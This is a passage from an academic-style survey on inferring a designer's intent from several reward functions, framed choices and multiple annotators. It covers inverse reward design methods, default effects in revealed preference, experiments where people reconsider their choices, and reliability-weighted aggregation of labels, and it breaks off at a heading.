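The benefit of separate design also depended on how many of the five terrain types each environment contained. Separate design did better than joint design when each environment contained three or four, and about as well when each contained two or all five. Two are easy to balance with either process, and with all five the designer has to set every weight in every environment anyway. The time savings were clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was still lower with separate design.

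In all of these studies, the researchers needed to know the true reward to calculate regret, so they showed participants the path it produced and asked them to write a function that would reproduce it. Unlike real designers, participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, notice that they had forgotten something, or apply the same trade-off in different settings. The results show that people translate a given aim into numbers more accurately one environment at a time, but not that a designer who starts with a vague aim would express the same intent in each environment.

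### When the functions are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if, given the true reward, what the designer writes for one environment doesn't depend on what she wrote for the others. But she might paste the office function into the hospital project without checking it. She has then made only one decision, but an observer who treats the copy as new evidence would square each likelihood in the office column, which raises the probability of "mostly speed" from 60% to 78%. Five copies would raise it to 97%.

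If she tests the copied function in the hospital and keeps it because the robot behaves well, her choice is real evidence of what she wants there. An observer who sees only the finished functions can't tell whether she did this. A record of her tests and revisions would help.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails when the same misunderstanding affects all of a designer's reward functions. A designer who grades each state by how good it looks at the moment, as many did in the study by Booth and colleagues, will make related mistakes in every environment, and writing more functions won't remove them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independence and suggest that future models allow for systematic errors.

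The formula also assumes that a single true reward exists. If the designer's priorities changed between the office and the hospital, the posterior can concentrate on a reward she never had, as in the two-room example.

### When the functions conflict

In the office and hospital example, the two functions conflicted only mildly. Suppose instead that the likelihoods for the three candidates, in the same order, are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0001 for the office function and 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.98 for the hospital function. Multiplying them gives the balanced reward a probability of 67%, though it is very unlikely given either function alone.

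If the observer's model of the designer is right, this conclusion is correct, because two moderate errors are more probable than one enormous error. But the model may be wrong. If the designer mislabeled one of the files, her true reward is probably at one of the extremes, which now share only 33% of the probability. No candidate explains both functions well, which is one warning sign that the model may be wrong. The largest product is 0.0004, compared with 0.18 in the earlier example.

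Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what to do when different sources of evidence about a person's preferences conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Her words lead to the inference that she prefers toast, and her choices to the inference that she prefers cake. At least one of these confident inferences is wrong, and the observer doesn't know which. Krasheninnikov et al. argue that the observer should then adopt a broader distribution that keeps several possibilities open.

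#### Booking a flight

Suppose an assistant can book Alice one of four flights. She has said she wants the shortest, which the assistant represents as a reward function in which an hour is worth $9. In the past she has tended to choose cheap flights, which suggests a reward function in which an hour is worth about 11 cents. The best flight depends on how much an hour is actually worth to her.

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
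|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

Averaging the weights in the two rewards gives a value of $1 an hour, so the assistant would book the $2 flight without asking Alice. But nothing she has said or done indicates $1 in particular. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should give some probability to rewards that favor each of the four flights, and ask her before booking.

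#### How Multitask Inverse Reward Design works

*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) combines two reward functions by mixing the behaviors they produce instead of their weights. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of paths in which 30% come from an agent that follows one reward and 70% from an agent that follows the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions produces a distribution of rewards.

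Each reward in this distribution leads to feature totals between those of the two original behaviors. If the original behaviors have the same total for a feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that total too. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, following any reward in the distribution is at least as good as the worse of the two original behaviors.

This guarantee can make the method too narrow. In the flight example, mixing the $1 and $9 options always gives an average price and duration that add up to 10, while the totals for the middle flights are 7 and 8. MIRD would therefore almost never suggest a middle flight. A variant, MIRD-IF, also includes rewards that take each weight from either source. One of these gives a dollar and an hour the same weight, which favors the $2 flight.

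#### Caution or usefulness

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared these methods in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough or directly into pasta, and it can turn dough into cake or toast. None of these steps is reversible, and a penalty discourages the agent from giving up options that might turn out to matter.

In one test, one reward strongly favored cake and the other strongly favored toast, while both mildly favored pasta. An agent using MIRD made dough, because neither reward would lead to pasta. An agent using MIRD-IF kept the flour, because the strong weights on cake and toast might both be mistaken, in which case pasta would be best.

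Which agent is right depends on how the errors arose. If at least one of the two rewards is correct, making dough is useful progress and keeping the flour wastes time. If each weight might be wrong independently, making dough could destroy the best option. MIRD treats agreement between two sources as reliable, so it won't correct an error they share, and sources from the same designer may well share errors.

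In another test, one reward function gave reward only for cake and the other only for toast, with different strengths. Of the seven methods, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at stopping the stronger reward from overwhelming the weaker one, though their agents sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. The kitchen is tiny, and in a realistic environment each sample from the distribution might require a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation.

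### Choosing the designer's next decision

A broad distribution is most useful if the observer can ask the designer to narrow it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe Alice, who is writing a reward function for a flight-booking assistant. She adds penalties for price and stopovers until the assistant picks the right flight, and then thinks she is finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one during testing.

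Inverse reward design would treat her view of overnight flights as unknown, but it couldn't determine that view. With the active method, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She would never have written either function herself, because both lead to flights worse than her favorite. Her choice of the daytime flight reveals a preference that her best function didn't.

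To select a question, the method calculates its expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain. The first term is large when the observer can't predict the designer's answer. The second is large when she would be unsure of her answer even if the true reward w were known. The best question is therefore one she can answer confidently but whose answer the observer can't predict.

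Small questions also make the normalizing term easier to compute, because it only has to cover the reward functions on offer. Like comparisons of behavior, they can reveal more in the long run, because the designer's answers also rank options that are not her favorite.

In simulations, a large set of options gave more information in the first round. But after as few as five rounds, small random questions led to better behavior in new environments than repeatedly asking for the best function overall, and carefully chosen questions did better still. The simulated designers answered according to the same logit model that the method uses to interpret their answers, so the results don't show how well people would answer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines this kind of active learning with cautious planning.

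#### Choosing the next environment

Questions about one environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there, so the engineer's view of lava would remain unknown. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore picks a new environment, the one with the largest expected information gain about the true reward, and the designer then writes a reward function for it. This works only if the candidate environments include the important situations.

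They tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, it led to less regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most nearby traffic and obstacles. Some of the most informative environments looked easy. In one, the road had only two other vehicles, but the current reward function caused the car to crash into one of them.

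They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write reward functions for how they wanted the car to drive. Unlike the participants in the study of separate design, these experts had to decide for themselves what good driving was. The researchers therefore had no true reward for measuring regret, so they counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Functions written with the method's environments caused the fewest violations.

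The criteria only roughly match what the experts wanted. In several of the environments the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules but narrowly missed another vehicle.

He and Dragan let the designer either write a function for the new environment alone or revise her function so that it works in every environment so far. If she revises it, their formula treats each revision as independent of the earlier ones, so it counts the original environment again in every round. This could make the observer overconfident in the same way as the copied office function.

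A new environment can also remind the designer of something she had left out. If she adds a feature, the method recalculates the posterior from all the functions she has written. Even the earlier ones might be informative about the new feature, if they led to behavior that happened to depend on it.

### What recent work has done with the idea

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward function works nearly as well as possible in the environment she designed it for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption. They treat the true reward as the written one plus an unknown correction, which they learn from human comparisons. A person compares the behavior of an agent trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy and says which is better.

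If the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviors correctly, the method tries to leave it unchanged. Otherwise, it prefers lowering the reward for the worse behavior to raising it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some unwanted behavior. In tests on several benchmarks, a simulated person who follows the logit rule provided the comparisons. The method needed far fewer of them than learning a reward from scratch, which suggests that even a badly flawed reward function contains a lot of usable information about intent.

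*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also focuses on rewards that are too generous, but it leaves the reward function unchanged and weakens learning wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong.

Language models can now write reward functions. *RDA* (2026) describes reward design as a search for the reward function that produces the behavior that best fits a designer's instruction. The designer's observed decision is then the instruction, and the reward function is only a means of carrying it out.

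But a language model may fail to write a good reward function even when given detailed instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. When the model was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the function it wrote was often no better aligned with that reward than one written without any description.

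Their alternative uses language models to propose a small set of features, then learns the features' weights from comparisons of imagined outcomes. It selects pairs of outcomes on which the still-plausible reward functions disagree most. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The resulting functions were much closer to the true reward. However, a known reward function or a language model made the comparisons, so the results don't show how well people can compare imagined outcomes.

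*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the distinction between proxy and true reward to prompts. A user's prompt leaves out requirements she took for granted and options she had already rejected, and an agent that satisfies only the wording can exploit these omissions. A series of prompts from one user could serve as several proxies for the same intent, but they would be far from independent, because people usually write each prompt in response to the result of the last one.

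#### How much a designer would have to write

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward function must contain to be safe if the designer fixes it in advance and a highly capable agent then maximizes it. They prove a lower bound that is roughly the product of two quantities. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, and the second is the number of alternatives the designer would need to specify in case some outcomes turn out to be unreachable. They estimate that in a complex environment, the designer could have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe.

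Ten reward functions would barely help more than one, since they provide at most about ten times as much information. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works, by getting feedback and asking the designer questions. This resembles the active methods, except that the questions continue after deployment.

The bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Inverse reward design and its successors usually assume instead that a few weights determine the value of every outcome. If that is true and the observer knows the right features, a modest number of decisions may be enough. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and find that the number of decisions needed stays large if any given group is unlikely to be within the agent's reach. How much several reward functions can reveal therefore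 depends on how well the designer's intent in familiar environments carries over to unfamiliar ones.

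## Separating lasting preferences from the effects of framing

Most methods of inferring intent treat whatever a designer's decisions have in common as evidence of what she wants. But her decisions can also share a *frame*, a feature of how a choice appears to her that affects what she chooses but not what she prefers. Defaults, the order of the options and whatever a screen makes most visible can all be frames.

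Suppose the route designer's software always pre-selects the faster route. She values an extra metre of distance from people at 3.5 minutes, but changing the selection takes effort, so she does it only if the other route is better by the equivalent of more than two minutes. She will then accept an extra metre only if it adds less than 1.5 minutes. Her choices will fit *w* = 1.5 perfectly, pass every consistency test and give the same estimate in every building where she uses this software.

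If the software pre-selected the wider route instead, she would give up the extra metre only when it added more than 5.5 minutes, and her choices would fit *w* = 5.5. Each record looks consistent on its own, so an observer has to see her choose under both defaults to notice that the default matters. The observer must then work out what she wants from conflicting choices.

### Stable answers that depend on the question

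One case of such disagreement is the preference reversals in Slovic's casino example, where people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The economists Grether and Plott expected in 1979 that stronger incentives and stricter controls would largely remove the effect. It persisted, as Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*

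Their own experiment shows how much people's choices and stated values can differ. Each of 184 people chose eight times between a safer bet, with an 80% chance of paying £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of paying £50. They also chose between each bet and various guaranteed amounts, four times per amount, which let the researchers estimate what each bet was worth to them. Finally, they used a slider to state a value for each bet four times.

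Only 13 people usually chose the bet they valued less when the researchers estimated the values from choices, compared with 118 when they used the stated values. All but one of those 118 valued the long shot more but usually chose the safer bet. In the most extreme cases, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, and still chose the safer bet all eight times.

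Random error can't explain this, because each kind of answer was fairly consistent. People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to do so for another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But their stated values for a long shot barely correlated with the values their choices implied for the same bet (0.17). The stated values averaged £18.32, while the values implied by choices averaged £6.55. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which measure reveals people's true preferences.

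Changing how a gamble is presented can also change people's choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed students the same pairs of investments once as a sequence of chances and once with the final probabilities worked out. Among those who completed both sessions, 26% of the initial answers differed between the two formats.

Even an irrelevant number can act as a frame. The behavioral economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but most students still offered more for the better of two similar products. The researchers called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. An observer who saw only one student's offers would find them sensible and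 might not suspect that an arbitrary number had set their overall level.

If Slovic is right that people often construct their preferences when asked, a designer who follows the default may have no underlying preference. In that case, the best evidence of a preference is a choice that stays the same under different frames.

### What a choice against the default reveals

Observers often see each person choose in only one frame, so they can't check whether that person would have chosen differently in another. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that observers can still learn what consistent people want, meaning those who would choose the same thing in either frame. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.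 The method requires four assumptions.

*Frame separability* means that the frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers. If someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it changes what she wants. A default may also fail this condition if people take it as advice. For instance, if a safety team had picked the default route, the designer might have a good reason to prefer it.

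*Frame exogeneity* means that the frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose in either frame. Assigning frames at random guarantees this.

Under the *consistency principle*, anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option. Ordinary revealed preference assumes that every choice matches a preference, which can't be true if the default changes some people's choices but not their preferences. The consistency principle drops this assumption only for the people whose choices change.

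*Frame monotonicity* means that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. It would fail if some customers shared their data only when sharing was not the default.

Customers who opt in to sharing would also share if sharing were the default, because that default could only push them further toward sharing. The 40% who opt in would therefore share in both frames, so they are consistent customers who prefer sharing. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out when sharing is the default are consistent customers who prefer privacy. The remaining 25% follow the default.

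| | Private when they must opt in | Share when they must opt in |
|---|---|---|
| **Private when they must opt out** | 35% | 0% |
| **Share when they must opt out** | 25% | 40% |

So 75% of customers are consistent, and the share of them who prefer sharing is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

A choice that follows the default reveals less about a person's preferences than one that goes against it. When customers must opt in to sharing their data, 60% keep it private, but only 35% of all customers would keep it private under either default. The other 25% go along with whatever the default is, so they might prefer either option. An observer can be sure that a customer who opts in wants to share, but can only infer that one who doesn't opt in has at least a 58% chance (35/60) of wanting privacy.

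The calculation could also apply to one designer's decisions if her software picked the default at random each time. It would then estimate how many of her decisions the default could change and what she preferred in the others.

#### When the assumptions fail

Suppose 10% of customers do the opposite of the default, perhaps because they distrust the company. They share their data when they must opt in and keep it private when they must opt out, so the calculation wrongly counts them both as customers who always share and as customers who never do. Only 30% of customers then share under both defaults, and 25% keep their data private under both. Consistent customers therefore make up 55% of the total rather than 75%, and 55% of the consistent customers prefer sharing, rather than 53%.

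The estimate barely changes because random assignment splits these contrary customers evenly between the two groups. Goldin and Reck prove that such customers always pull the estimate toward one half, so if most consistent people appear to prefer one option, the true majority is at least as large. But the observer learns much less about everyone else. With monotonicity, between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer sharing, while without it the share could be anything from 5% to 100%. Most people could even choose one option under both defaults when most of them prefer the other.

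A bias that is present in every frame is harder to detect. Goldin and Reck describe people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, where the default varies at random. Some of them give too much weight to the present, by their own long-term standards, and take the smaller payment under both defaults. Under the consistency principle, their impatience then counts as a preference. An observer could detect this bias by also offering the choice with both payments far in the future, but only if she suspected that timing mattered. Likewise, varying which route the software pre-selects would not reveal that the designer's screen always shows distances in small type.

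### Keeping only the choices that no frame reverses

In 2009, the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, which Goldin and Reck summarize as inferring preferences only from choices that a person makes consistently. In the route example, the designer accepts an extra metre under both defaults when it adds less than 1.5 minutes, and rejects it under both when it adds more than 5.5 minutes. Between those values, her answer depends on the default, so the observer ignores it. The observer concludes that *w* is between 1.5 and 5.5, which is correct but imprecise.

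The midpoint, 3.5, is right here only because she is equally reluctant to change either default. If she needed a bigger advantage to give up a wide route than to give up a fast one, the midpoint would be too high.

Unlike Goldin and Reck's method, this rule doesn't require every frame to push in the same direction. However, the observer has to see the same person choose in each frame, which is rare in everyday data, and seeing one frame may affect how that person responds to the next. This is less of a problem for a designer who makes many decisions, since an observer could repeat a question weeks later under a different default. The rule also can't be used to infer what people want when the frame changes their choices, which is when someone setting the default most needs to know.

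### What people who follow the default want

Goldin and Reck address this problem with data from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the company pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Enrollment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. The default therefore made no difference to 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll.

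An observer who simply averaged the two enrollment rates would get 67.5%, but would be assuming that half of the employees who follow the default prefer to enroll. Nothing in the data supports that assumption. Averaging answers across frames therefore doesn't remove the effect of framing, even when the frames are chosen at random.

The share of all employees who preferred to enroll depends on what we assume about those who followed the default.

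| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who preferred to enroll | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They would have overridden the default if enough had been at stake for them | 56% | 69% |

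The data cast doubt on the assumption that consistent and inconsistent employees want the same thing. Groups of employees who were more consistent also tended to have a stronger preference for enrolling. Comparing similar employees corrects for some of this, but not for differences in how much the decision matters to each person. Someone who would gain a lot from the plan will sign up whatever the default, whereas someone who would gain only a little may just accept the default, so consistent people tend to be those with strong preferences.

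The same is likely true of a designer's decisions. She overrides the software when the difference between two routes matters to her, so her overrides are reliable evidence of what she wants in similar cases, but weaker evidence of what she wants when the difference is small.

An observer can learn more by changing how strongly the default affects people. In the privacy example, suppose the company simplifies its settings, and 45% of customers now share when they must opt in and 50% share when they must opt out. Now 95% of customers are consistent, up from 75%. The share who consistently choose to share rises from 40% to 45%, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share. The possible share of all customers who prefer sharing narrows from 40–65% to 45–50%. This works only if the simpler settings don't change what anyone prefers or make anyone less consistent. Giving a designer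 more time or a clearer screen might have a similar effect.

### Letting people reconsider

A more direct approach is to show people their conflicting answers and ask what they want to do about them. Benjamin and colleagues tried this with 596 students at Cornell University, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The experiment presented the same underlying choices in seven formats. When a student answered differently in two closely related formats, the program showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to match. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

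Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later for another session. Their answers conflicted in 22.4% of possible cases initially and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The program also asked students to reconsider some pairs of answers that already matched. They changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, so they weren't changing answers just because the program asked them to reconsider.

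One kind of inconsistency didn't decline when students reconsidered their choices. Some students chose differently when the screen also showed, in gray, events that could have happened earlier but had not. They may have considered those events relevant, in which case showing them was not just a change in framing. Reconsideration can therefore help an observer find out, rather than assume, which features of a question a person considers irrelevant.

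The researchers also estimated how cautious the students were about risk. After the students reconsidered their choices, the variance of the random error fell by 70%. Their average caution did not clearly change, although the estimates were imprecise. For the group as a whole, reconsidering seems to have removed mainly errors that would have averaged out over many choices anyway.

#### Do people want to follow the rules they break?

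Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people which of six standard rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. To give participants a reason to answer carefully, the researchers told them that any rule they selected might later make a choice for them, with real money at stake. Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was.

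On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule, but those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and kept both in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that people corrected once they understood them.

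Participants might have changed their choices just to please the experimenters. To check this, the experimenters also offered them the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants selected these opposite rules. When their choices then broke an opposite rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it 20% of the time, so part of the 47% rate for the original rules may reflect a willingness to go along with any rule.

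The results also varied widely between rules. The table shows the number of conflicts and how often participants changed their choices to fit a rule they had selected.

| Rule | The rule itself | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from three options, choose it when one of the others is gone | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
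| Consistency: answer the same question the same way | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence: ignore whatever two gambles have in common | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence: keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalyzed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), giving people who broke a rule several times no more weight than those who broke it once. They reproduced the overall result, but the difference between a rule and its opposite was statistically clear only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. For consistency, there were too few conflicts with the opposite rule to tell. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people had also found no difference for independence.

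Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of the rule, compared with 7% of their violations of the opposite rule. This supports the original finding for that rule, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. The opposite rule was also selected by 51% of participants, which suggests that many were not reading carefully or were willing to accept almost any rule.

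#### Rejecting a rule or failing to notice

When people leave a conflict in place, they may disagree with the rule or may not understand how they broke it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity could explain much of the difference between rules, since independence, branch independence and dominance all involve combining probabilities. Dominance fits this explanation well. More participants selected it than any other rule (90%), and few people would defend choosing a gamble with worse chances at every amount, yet participants left 49% of their conflicts with dominance unchanged.

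The evidence on independence is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues broke this rule into six simpler ones, and the students they studied became more consistent with all but one of them. That suggests people accept the simpler rules but have trouble seeing what those rules imply together. But Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence even after reading arguments for it. These people may have understood the rule and rejected it.

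*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), reaches a very different conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. The researchers left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the standard rules look better by comparison. They also chose gambles where people might have a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. In one pair, the gamble with better overall chances has a 20% chance of paying nothing when the other would have paid €30.

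Participants reviewed all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional, but violations of dominance were split roughly evenly.

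The studies disagree partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected a rule before breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues did the same with their own data, the intentional share of violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity. People who want to follow a rule often treat their violations as mistakes, but many people don't want to follow it.

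The revision screen also has a default, which is to change nothing. In the experiment by Herweg and colleagues, earlier answers stayed in place unless the participant clicked a button to change them. A participant counted as intentionally breaking a rule if she had not selected it, broke it and then never clicked the button, though she may just have wanted to finish. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, a changed answer is stronger evidence of a participant's preferences than an unchanged one.

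Fatigue probably matters too. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants had to pay a dollar to keep a choice for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. But inertia can't explain all the intentional violations. Participants had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of these cases, compared with 3% of the cases classed as mistakes.

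### Is a revised choice closer to intent?

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They acknowledge that this might be false, since removing some obstacles to good judgment but not others could make a choice worse. In support of the assumption, they found no sign that people switched back and forth over repeated rounds of revision.

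Students may still have changed answers because they felt pressure to appear consistent. The matching pairs in the experiment show that students didn't change answers at random, but these pairs can't rule out that pressure, because a student whose answers already match has no reason to feel it. Offering the option to keep both answers reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

It is also unclear whether people who revise their choices have thought harder. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). People who changed their choices also responded faster than those who dropped the rule, perhaps because they strongly preferred to follow it or because they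 accepted the suggestion without much thought.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments with more than 4,000 people to compare three ways an observer might identify mistakes without asking anyone to revise their choices. Checking whether people understood the question missed many objectively wrong choices. Confidence ratings were unreliable because people often reported low confidence when the outcome was uncertain or the options were nearly equal, not because they thought they had chosen badly. The third method was to look for the same patterns in similar tasks that involved no risk and had a right answer. This comparison suggested that avoiding small risks was a mistake, whereas the confidence ratings suggested that taking them was.

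These results concern gambles, and designers may respond differently to questions about their own work. The most useful test may be whether a revised choice lasts. If the route designer sees that she accepted an extra metre for 3 minutes under one default and declined it under the other, she might decide to accept it under both. If she also decides to decline it for 4 minutes, the range for *w* narrows from 1.5–5.5 to 3–4. An observer could then ask about similar routes a few weeks later, with a different layout and without mentioning her earlier answers.

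## Combining the decisions of several people

Many people's decisions shape most AI systems. An observer who combines those decisions has to know how the people's aims are related, because the same decisions can support different conclusions. The people may share one aim but pursue it with different skill, they may have different aims, or they may be deciding on behalf of someone else, as annotators often do.

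### One aim, different skill

Suppose five people choose between pairs of routes for the delivery robot, all trying to apply the same written policy. One of them is right 95% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is then right about 80% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. If an observer knew each person's chance *p* of being right, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would give each vote a weight of

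log(p / (1 − p))

The best judge's vote has a weight of 2.94, while the other four votes have weights of 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The observer should therefore always follow the best judge. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for one route counts in favor of the other.

The observer usually doesn't know the right answers, so can't simply look up how often each person is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, estimating each observer's error rates even when the true answer was unavailable. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze a simple version in which each person has a single *p*:

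1. Start with a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate each person's *p* as the share of their answers that match the provisional ones.
3. Use the resulting weights to work out a new probability for each answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

This procedure, called *expectation maximization*, works because people who are usually right also tend to agree with one another. It can settle on a poor solution if the provisional answers are bad. The observer also can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong, so they have to assume that people are, on average, right more often than wrong.

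Weighting by reliability helps most when good judges are rare. If 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 always know the answer and the rest guess, Gao and Zhou's analysis implies that a majority vote will be wrong about 16% of the time. Reliability weighting can find the 100 experts, but the guarantee they prove requires more questions than the square of the number of people. For this crowd, that is more than 100 million questions, each answered by all 10,000 people.

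A plain vote can also be better than a procedure that learns how much weight to give each person. Gao and Zhou describe a group in which half the people are good at a common type of question and guess at a rare type, while the other half do the reverse. The procedure learns mainly from the common questions, so even on the rare ones it gives most of the weight to people who are guessing. If a team mostly routes robots through offices, the procedure could give too little weight to the members who know hospitals.

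The method also assumes that people's errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the method's key assumption. If three annotators share a misconception, their agreement makes all three look reliable.

#### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Inverse reinforcement learning can allow for unequal skill by giving each demonstrator a separate rationality parameter β while keeping one reward function for everyone. A choice by a careful person, with a high β, then changes the posterior more than the same choice by a careless one. The observer can estimate people's relative skill from their choices, but only if they share a reward, as the experts in Rolland and colleagues' work do.

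The table shows how often three people would accept an extra metre of distance in exchange for two different amounts of time. The first person values the metre at 3.5 minutes. The second values it equally but is less careful, with a third of the first person's β. The third is as careful as the first but values the metre at only 2.5 minutes.

| Person | Accepts for 2 minutes | Accepts for 4 minutes |
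|---|---|---|
| *w* = 3.5, β = 1 | 82% | 38% |
| *w* = 3.5, β = 1/3 | 62% | 46% |
| *w* = 2.5, β = 1 | 62% | 18% |

The careless person and the person with a different aim behave identically at 2 minutes and differ only at the second duration. An observer who has seen only one kind of choice can therefore mistake a difference in aims for a difference in skill.

### Different aims

Suppose 70% of a team always prefers the safer route and 30% always prefers the faster one. Reliability weighting would mistakenly treat the minority as nearly always wrong and count its votes for the faster route as evidence for the safer one.

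*Multiple-intention inverse reinforcement learning* instead sorts demonstrations into groups and infers a separate reward for each group. It often uses expectation maximization too, alternating between estimating which group each demonstration came from and refitting each group's reward. Suppose two groups are equally large and both have β = 1, but one values an extra metre at one minute and the other at five. If someone accepts the metre in exchange for three minutes, there is an 88% chance that she belongs to the group that values it at five. If she accepts the same trade again, the chance rises to 98%.

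The procedure sorts demonstrations, so it can place one person's decisions in two groups if her aims change. Like reliability weighting, it can get stuck on a poor solution. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) reduce this risk by first clustering similar demonstrations, and prove that this gives nearly optimal rewards if the groups behave differently enough. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most of these methods can handle only discrete states. One application used 17 discrete features to sort students into types by their learning behavior.

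#### How many groups?

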